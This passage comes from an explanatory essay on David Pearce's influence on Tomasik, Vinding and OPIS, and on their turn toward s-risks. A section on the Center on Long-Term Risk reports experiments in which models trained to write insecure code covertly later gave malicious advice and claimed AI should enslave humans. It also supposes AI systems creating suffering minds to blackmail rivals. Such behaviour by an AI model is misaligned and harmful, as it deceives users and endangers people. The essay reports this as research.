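He no longer has the role. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Team* page for November 2026 lists six advisors, including Tomasik and Vollmer but not Pearce. Seven of the other eleven earlier advisors have also left the list. One of those seven is now a trustee, and most of the rest were academics with posts elsewhere. The Center therefore seems to have reduced its outside advisors generally, and nothing suggests a quarrel with Pearce.

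### Magnus Vinding

The writer Magnus Vinding supports the abolitionist project in principle, but in *Controlling for a thinker's big idea* he uses Pearce as an example of someone overconfident about the importance of his own main proposal. Vinding's testimony about Pearce's influence is more credible because he is also a critic.

Vinding writes in the post *Priorities for reducing suffering* that Pearce's manifesto and the abolitionist project largely inspired his focus on suffering. They gradually "eased my optimistic mind into prioritizing suffering". He thinks that without them he might have remained as opposed to suffering-focused views as he was eight years earlier, before he encountered Pearce's work.

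Vinding's account goes further than Tomasik's, because Vinding also says what he might believe if he had never read Pearce. It also suggests how Pearce influenced him. Someone who looks forward to a happy future may not want to spend long on a theory that gives happiness no weight. Pearce offered Vinding a future of superhuman bliss, and Vinding came to prioritize suffering along the way. Pearce hopes his talk of bliss will work like this, and Vinding cites his own case as evidence that it can. It is hard to say how often it does, since readers who liked the bliss but never became concerned about suffering have no reason to write about the experience.

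The two men stayed in contact. Vinding edited a 2017 collection of Pearce's writing, *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?*, and repeatedly questioned him about his theory of mind. Pearce believes that reality consists of experience and that physics describes how it behaves. Vinding struggled to understand the theory and eventually wrote an essay explaining it. Tomasik, by contrast, treats consciousness as a concept that people apply to certain physical systems, much as they apply the concept of justice.

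By 2020, Pearce's project had only a small place in Vinding's programme. *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (Vinding, 2020) gives it one chapter of about eight pages. The same half of the book also covers cooperation, concern for animals and s-risks. When Vinding introduced the book on the EA Forum, he included an endorsement from Pearce, who called the book inspiring and its subject "the world's most important issue".

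In the same year, Vinding co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering with Tobias Baumann, according to Sentientism's *Tobias Baumann*. Sentientism's *Magnus Vinding* describes its mission as reducing severe suffering while taking all sentient beings into account. Baumann had written for the Foundational Research Institute and is now a trustee of the Center on Long-Term Risk. Tomasik advises both centres. This circle is small, and two of its most prominent members say Pearce helped change their priorities.

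Pearce's influence on Baumann is less clear. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *How Can We Best Reduce Suffering?* page quotes Pearce calling Baumann's book on s-risks, *Avoiding the Worst*, one of the most important and disturbing books he had read. If anything, this is evidence that Pearce learned from Baumann.

### The Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering

Jonathan Leighton, whose background is in molecular biology, founded the Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering (OPIS) in 2016, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Jonathan Leighton*. OPIS is a Swiss non-profit association headquartered in Geneva.

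OPIS campaigns for people with terminal cancer in poorer countries to have access to morphine. Its work with partners in Burkina Faso led the country to begin setting up a national palliative care programme. OPIS also campaigns for legal access to psychedelics that can stop or prevent cluster headaches, which are among the most painful conditions known. One of its partnerships helped a Canadian patient become the first person with cluster headaches to get official permission to use psilocybin. OPIS also calls for an end to factory farming. It now focuses mainly on persuading governments to put the prevention of intense suffering first, and in June 2025 it published a long document on the subject, *Compassionate Governance*.

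Like Pearce, OPIS gives priority to suffering, but it differs from him on the point that troubled him most, the treatment of minor pains. It calls its position "xNU+". The "x" means that the priority covers only extreme or intense suffering, and OPIS explicitly excludes pinpricks and occasional headaches. "NU" comes from negative utilitarianism, though OPIS rejects adding up suffering and happiness. With the plus sign, OPIS acknowledges that people need and want happy, meaningful lives.

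OPIS explains this position by appealing to compassion and the Golden Rule, without mentioning Pearce. It refers readers to Leighton's 2023 book, *The Tango of Ethics*, for the full argument. Leighton published an earlier book on compassion and ethics in 2011, five years before founding OPIS.

The only documented link between Pearce and OPIS is therefore advisory. The EA Forum entry on Pearce lists him on OPIS's advisory board, but it also lists him on the Center on Long-Term Risk's, and that listing is out of date. OPIS names no advisors in its current self-description. Pearce approves of its work. Asked in Sentience Research's *Suffering Abolitionism* what young abolitionists should do, he suggested earning to give, setting up a website and editing Wikipedia, among other things, and told them to speak to Manu Herrán and his colleagues at OPIS.

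Pearce has also joined the advisory boards of the Qualia Research Institute, which studies consciousness, and Herbivorize Predators, which aims to turn carnivores into herbivores. He is director of bioethics at Invincible Wellbeing. These affiliations show that he is well regarded among people who share his interests, but he is unlikely to have shaped every organisation that lists him.

### Other routes to the same ideas

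People could conclude that suffering might deserve priority without reading Pearce. Popper and Hedenius both argued for giving it special weight decades before *The Hedonistic Imperative*, and Buddhists have aimed to end suffering for more than two thousand years. In 2017 the Foundational Research Institute published a page on tranquilism, a theory that an experience is bad because of the craving to change it. This theory is closer to Buddhist ethics than to anything distinctive in Pearce.

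Even in Tomasik's case, which is the best documented, Pearce was one influence among several. Tomasik credits Pearce, Singer, the philosopher Bernard Rollin and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng for his interest in wild-animal suffering, particularly among insects and other invertebrates. Singer had also helped to make Tomasik a utilitarian.

Contemporaries nevertheless considered Pearce influential. In *Four Focus Areas of Effective Altruism* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, named Singer, Pearce and Tomasik as major inspirations for the part of the movement concerned with animal suffering. Muehlhauser knew the movement well and was not promoting Pearce's programme. But Pearce had influenced Tomasik, so the list partly counts Pearce's influence twice. It is also weak evidence that Pearce spread negative utilitarianism, because classical utilitarians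 such as Singer can care about animals just as much.

One way to separate Pearce's influence from that of these other sources is to look for his most distinctive ideas, such as abolishing suffering through genetic engineering and replacing pain with gradients of bliss. These ideas play little part in OPIS's campaigns or the Center on Long-Term Risk's research. This weakens the case that Pearce influenced OPIS, where there is no testimony, but doesn't refute it, because Tomasik and Vinding also gave biotechnology a low priority and both credit Pearce with helping to change their minds.

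### Pearce's reach today

Pearce is still invited to speak to people who work on animals and technology. In March 2025, he spoke at the AI for Animals conference in Berkeley about using genome reform and artificial intelligence to build a welfare state for all species. He also spoke at its London event that May and at the Sentient Futures Summit in 2026. These invitations show that organisers think he is worth hearing, but not how many listeners he persuades. Tomasik believes that Pearce's work has had "an enormous impact" in spreading concern for suffering, given how many people it has reached, but gives no figures.

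BLTC Research as an organisation has had much less influence than Pearce himself. Tomasik and Vinding credit Pearce and his writing but don't mention BLTC, whose role was to publish the manifesto they read. BLTC's standard advice to supporters is to put up a web page. Pearce gave Tomasik the same advice, but he also answered Tomasik's letter, reserved the domain and kept helping for eight years.

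BLTC's enormous book catalogue is poor evidence of a readership. In January 2026, shortly after a Russian supporter generated a book from a single prompt, Pearce wrote on HedWeb that BLTC should be using artificial intelligence to produce "quadrillions of books" in support of the abolitionist project. He called it "AI slopaganda", but expected its quality to surpass that of human advocates' work soon, including his own.

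## Why did people inspired by Pearce choose different priorities?

Tomasik and Vinding share Pearce's aim of reducing suffering, but neither has made the abolitionist project a priority. They think the futures that go catastrophically wrong matter most, and that better genes would do little to prevent them.

### Fates worse than extinction

Researchers call the danger of such a future an s-risk, short for "suffering risk". *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines it as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. The paper cites estimates that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds and that humanity could eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies. If even a small fraction of those minds lived in hellish conditions, their suffering would reach that scale.

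In *S-risks*, a talk for the Foundational Research Institute, Daniel (2017) ranked risks by how many individuals they affect and how badly. A fatal car crash kills one or a few people. Extinction kills everyone and prevents all future generations. An s-risk is worse on both counts, because it could reach sentient beings throughout the universe and leave them in a condition worse than death.

Daniel introduced s-risks as the worst kind of existential risk, but some s-risks may not be existential risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) describes a future with 10³⁵ happy beings and 10²⁵ unhappy ones. Civilisation has lost little of its potential in this future, because there are ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one. Yet the unhappy beings outnumber all the humans who have ever lived by roughly a hundred trillion to one.

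Work against extinction may therefore do nothing about s-risks. A bunker that helps people survive a disaster makes a future more likely without improving the odds that it will be good. Conversely, Daniel says, a superintelligent AI that shut itself down after 1,000 years could still kill everyone before then, but it could not cause suffering beyond that point.

DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* classifies s-risks by cause. Some would be side effects of pursuing other goals. For example, a superintelligence might build worker programs that feel pain because pain is an efficient way to guide behaviour. Others would be deliberate, as when one AI system creates suffering minds to blackmail another that cares about them. Suffering can also arise without anyone's involvement, as it did when animals evolved on Earth.

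### How the idea developed

Tomasik's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011) described several of these dangers before the term was in use. In the current version, last updated in 2019, he estimates a 70% probability that space colonisation would cause more suffering than it prevented, leaving aside any compromises between people with different values.

The essay mentions Pearce's idea of cosmic rescue missions only to dispute it. Tomasik calls it a nice idea but points out that nobody has found any aliens to rescue, that most alien life would probably resemble bacteria or plants, and that environmentalists might object to interfering with it. Meanwhile, humans could carry animals from Earth, which certainly can suffer, to planets that have no life.

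Tomasik also argues that colonisation would probably increase suffering even if every planet within reach contained suffering animals and the colonists were determined to help them. Life on a planet's surface captures only a tiny part of its star's energy. A civilisation that captured much more could run vastly more minds, and the suffering of a small proportion of them could outweigh all the suffering the colonists prevented. He still advises people who worry about suffering not to fight colonisation, because he thinks they would probably lose and could achieve more by offering to cooperate in return for safeguards.

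The Foundational Research Institute developed the idea further. Its 2016 article distinguished s-risks from existential risks and credited Tomasik with essentially coining the term. Daniel presented the concept at an effective altruism conference in Boston in 2017, and Sotala and Gloor published their paper in the journal *Informatica* the same year. Daniel knew of no other effective altruist organisation that explicitly focused on s-risks. A later reference entry, *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, lists two: the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Center for Reducing Suffering.

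Of these four founding texts, Tomasik's essay and Sotala and Gloor's paper cite Pearce. Sotala and Gloor cite *The Hedonistic Imperative* twice. They quote Pearce's remark about Auschwitz as an expression of the intuition that nothing can compensate for torture, and they suggest that designers might avoid s-risks by building minds motivated by gradients of bliss. That suggestion extends Pearce's idea from animals to machines, but it is only one sentence in a long paper. The current versions of the 2016 article and Daniel's talk don't mention Pearce. The concept of s-risks came from Tomasik, and Pearce's direct contribution to it was small.

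### From cosmic suffering to language models

By 2025 the institute, now called the Center on Long-Term Risk, was running experiments on language models. In *2025 Plans*, Taylor and Cook (2025) said they wanted to build expertise and working relationships with AI companies, safety researchers and government AI safety institutes.

One of the Center on Long-Term Risk's two main research agendas concerns personas, the characters that language models adopt. The Center's *Research* page describes experiments in which its staff and outside colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. In as many as half of cases, the models then misbehaved in unrelated conversations, giving malicious advice and asserting that AI should enslave humans. The Center considers malicious personas especially worrying because a powerful system with one might cause suffering on purpose. According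 to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, the Center has also investigated whether training models on games where one player's gain is another's loss makes them spiteful.

The Center's staff led the development of a remedy called inoculation prompting. In one test, every answer in the training data was in Spanish and capital letters. During training, the researchers added an instruction to always speak Spanish, and afterward they removed it. The model had learned to write in capitals but still answered in English, apparently because the instruction already accounted for the Spanish. The same method can stop a model from picking up malicious habits.

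The other agenda concerns conflict between AI systems. It covers "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to the way parties bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever their original strategies. Suppose two systems would fight if their negotiations failed. They might agree in advance to simulate the fight and divide the disputed resources according to the result, which would spare both the damage. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that the center published this agenda in April 2026, that it was narrowing its work on personas to malevolent ones, and that a staff shortage was holding back its work on bargaining.

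Neither agenda involves genetics, mood or wild animals. In *David Pearce on Longtermism*, Pearce describes a similar shift among effective altruists generally, from relieving existing suffering to AI safety and then to the very distant future.

### Tomasik's doubts about biotechnology

Tomasik's main reason for not working on Pearce's programme is that he expects machines to replace biological life. He thinks it more likely than not that most of Earth's biological life will disappear within a few centuries. If it survives, he argues, either civilisation will have collapsed and nobody will have the resources to redesign ecosystems, or civilisation will be more advanced and able to redesign them more cheaply. Pearce told Joy in 2025 that he expected suffering to last at least several more centuries. If both men are right, most biological life could be gone before Pearce's programme is finished.

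Leaving the task to a richer civilisation would mean that animals suffer for centuries more. That is a serious drawback, unless people can do more good in the meantime by working on something else. Tomasik thinks they can, by influencing who controls the future and what those in control value.

Tomasik worries that a technology for abolishing suffering might not remain in use. If the capacity to suffer gives people any competitive advantage, those who keep it will tend to displace those who give it up, unless a global authority can stop the competition. He suspects it does, because evolution produced both happiness and suffering rather than Pearce's gradients of bliss. This is weak evidence about engineered minds, because natural selection can only modify what already exists. But Sotala and Gloor report a similar concern from Bostrom, who pointed out that anxious or unhappy digital workers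 might be the most productive.

The research could also backfire. Advances in neuroscience might speed up the development of machine intelligence and help people create digital minds that suffer.

Even in the short term, Tomasik doubts that improving human moods needs more advocates. People in rich countries already pay for treatments, which gives companies an incentive to develop better ones, and wealthy parents will want designer babies whether or not philosophers encourage them. Pearce relies on the same self-interest when he predicts that parents will choose cheerful children. If he is right, his advocacy makes less difference, at least for humans.

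Animals cannot pay for treatment, and few people work on technologies to make them happier. Tomasik thinks indifference to animals would also prevent anyone from using such technologies on a large scale. He notes that people hesitate to use gene drives on mosquitoes, even though doing so could save more than a million human lives a year. He finds it almost unimaginable that they would take greater risks for the sake of the insects themselves.

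### Fewer wild animals or happier ones?

Tomasik would rather reduce the number of wild animals, especially invertebrates, by encouraging economic activities that already destroy their habitats. He tentatively guesses that humans may already have reduced total suffering on Earth by about 10% in this way. He suggests spending less on conservation and rewilding, and says palm-oil production in Indonesia might be a helpful form of development, though he isn't certain of its net effect on insects.

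Pearce wants to keep wild animals and change them. He told Joy that pilot projects could show how blissful ecosystems without predators might work, but admitted that these were still wholly theoretical. Tomasik's approach has the practical advantage that people already clear land for profit. But it conflicts with Pearce's rule that everyone should respect the sanctity of life, because clearing a forest kills the animals living there.

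Pearce and Tomasik's disagreement is harder to explain by their views on value. For a strict negative utilitarian, an insect that never hatches is as good as one engineered never to suffer. Pearce therefore has to object on the grounds that weakening the rule against killing would have bad consequences, while Tomasik's case depends on his guess that habitat loss prevents more suffering than it causes.

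### Can computers suffer?

If Pearce is right about consciousness, the machines that Tomasik expects to replace us will feel nothing. Pearce's argument concerns the binding problem, the question of how separate events in a brain produce a single experience. Someone watching a red ball roll past sees one moving ball, not separate patches of redness, roundness and motion. But the brain has about 86 billion neurons, and even if each had a tiny experience of its own, it isn't obvious why those experiences would combine into one mind.

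Pearce asks us to imagine replacing every 1 and 0 in a digital computer with a speck of experience. The program would run exactly as before, and the specks would remain separate however fast or complicated the program was, so nobody would be there to suffer. Since the same reasoning seems to apply to neurons, Pearce needs to explain why brains are different. He proposes that a brain's activity forms a single quantum state, which unites the specks in a way that ordinary computing cannot.

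He told Joy that this is a minority view but that an experiment could settle it. Researchers would look for the interference patterns that such quantum states should leave in the nervous system and check whether their structure perfectly matches that of conscious experience. He also conceded that if digital computers can support minds that feel pleasure and pain, the abolitionist project as he conceives it "would be transformed".

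Tomasik replies that even someone who shares Pearce's doubts should give digital suffering some probability, and that there could be far more digital minds than biological ones. Suppose the future will contain 50 units of biological suffering, and 10,000 units of digital suffering if computers can suffer. A 1% chance that they can adds 100 expected units, twice the biological total. Pearce would have to be more than 99.5% confident that computers cannot suffer for biological suffering to remain the larger concern.

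That places a lot of confidence in an unusual theory of physics whose decisive experiment has not yet been done. Daniel says that most contemporary views in the philosophy of mind allow for artificial sentience in principle. But Tomasik's reply is weaker when the probability is very small, because almost any speculation could then dominate our plans if the stakes were high enough. Daniel answers this objection to concern about s-risks by arguing that their probability is not negligible.

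Even if Pearce's theory is correct, some s-risks would remain. People could still spread suffering animals to other planets. Pearce told Joy that an unconscious superintelligence could fill the world with "dolorium", matter arranged to suffer, without understanding what it was doing.

Neither Pearce nor Tomasik expects intelligence alone to make a digital machine compassionate, but their reasons differ. Pearce thinks such a machine could never grasp that suffering is objectively bad, because it has never felt any. Tomasik doubts that there are objective moral truths to discover, and adds that a superintelligence might not care about them even if there were. He notes that many intelligent people know that meat production causes suffering and eat meat anyway. They discussed the nature of ethics and its relevance to AI in *The Metaethics of Joy, Suffering, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018),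 a Future of Life Institute podcast episode.

### Vinding's four reasons

Vinding is also sceptical of digital minds. In *Conversation with David Pearce about digital sentience and the binding problem*, he says that many people take it for granted that such minds are possible, and that the question matters greatly for priorities. But he doesn't think it explains his disagreement with Pearce. He gives four reasons for putting other work ahead of the abolitionist project, and none of them depends on computers being able to suffer.

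He cites studies suggesting that people who have suffered tend to become more empathetic. If so, removing the capacity to suffer might make people less willing to help others, and gene editing would do more good by increasing compassion. Tomasik raises the same worry but admits that the opposite could be true, since people with richer emotional lives might be more compassionate. Supporters of Pearce's programme could in any case try to raise mood and compassion together.

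Vinding also argues that the main obstacle is a lack of political will, so people who want the project to succeed should work mostly on humanity's values. Pearce largely agrees about the obstacle. He told Joy that reproductive gene editing had stalled after a Chinese scientist created gene-edited babies.

Vinding considers his third reason the most important. People trying to minimise suffering should concentrate on the worst possible futures, because those contain most of the expected suffering, just as a government trying to maximise tax revenue should concentrate on the rich, who have most of the money. A future in which campaigners complete the abolitionist project a century early is almost by definition not one of the worst.

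His last reason is that the appeal of eliminating suffering completely could distract people from preventing a larger amount of it elsewhere. People tend to care more about helping 10 individuals out of 10 than 10 out of 100, although the benefit is the same. Complete abolition also invites objections about safety that a campaign against intense suffering would avoid.

### Comparing two futures

Suppose an ordinary future has a probability of 0.99 and contains 100 units of suffering, while a worst case has a probability of 0.01 and contains 1,000,000. One group of campaigners can halve the suffering in the ordinary future, and another can reduce the probability of the worst case from 0.01 to 0.0099.

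| | Worst case contains 1,000,000 | Worst case contains 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected suffering from the ordinary future | 99 | 99 |
| Expected suffering from the worst case | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Worst case's share of expected suffering | 99% | 91% |
| Saved by halving ordinary suffering | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| Saved by making the worst case less likely | 100 | 10 |

A tiny reduction in the probability of the larger worst case prevents about twice as much suffering as transforming the ordinary future, but with the smaller worst case, transforming the ordinary future prevents more. (The table omits the 0.01 units of suffering added when an ordinary future replaces the worst case.) The two campaigns prevent equal amounts of suffering when the worst case contains about 495,000 units.

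The right-hand column also shows a gap in the comparison with taxes. The worst case still accounts for 91% of expected suffering, but working on the ordinary future prevents almost five times as much suffering as working on the worst case. Campaigners can't determine where they can prevent the most suffering just from knowing where most of it lies. Daniel similarly rejects the argument that people should work on s-risks simply because they are the worst risks. Their probability, the difficulty of preventing them and the number of people already trying also matter.

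Nobody has reliable figures for any of this. Vinding's conclusion is plausible if a small group can measurably reduce the chance of a catastrophe, but he cannot show that it can. Pearce would have just as much trouble showing that his advocacy could halve the suffering in an ordinary future.

### Technology or values first?

Vinding says he and Pearce have agreed in conversation that avoiding worst-case outcomes is plausibly the main priority. He doubts that promoting the abolitionist project is among the ten best ways to avoid them, though he still considers it much better than most things people could do.

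Vinding considers an analogy with smallpox that could support Pearce. Eradicating the disease on Earth was plausibly the best way to keep people from carrying it into space, and abolishing suffering here might likewise keep it from spreading. He replies that smallpox was much simpler to remove, because pain has a function in animals and smallpox does not. He adds that governments already backed eradication, so extra campaigners would have achieved more elsewhere. That point doesn't apply to Pearce's project, which has no comparable government support.

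Pearce argues that people can have a serious ethical debate about the future of sentience only once they know what is technically possible. Vinding doubts that ignorance of the technical possibilities is the main problem. Factory farming is technically straightforward to end, yet most people continue to pay for it. He expects reasoned arguments and information about horrific suffering to change more minds than technical plans for abolishing it.

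Factory farming also illustrates why Pearce puts so much faith in technology. He told Joy that people would probably outlaw the remaining factory farms once most of the world had switched to cultured meat and similar products, because it is easy to be moral when it requires no sacrifice. Sotala and Gloor cite a similar argument that people are mostly lazy, not evil, and will abandon cruel practices when kinder ones become more efficient.

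This hope is reasonable in the case of slaughterhouses, where suffering is a by-product that buyers would do without. It offers little protection against an AI system that creates suffering minds to extort concessions from a rival, because the threat works only if the victims suffer.
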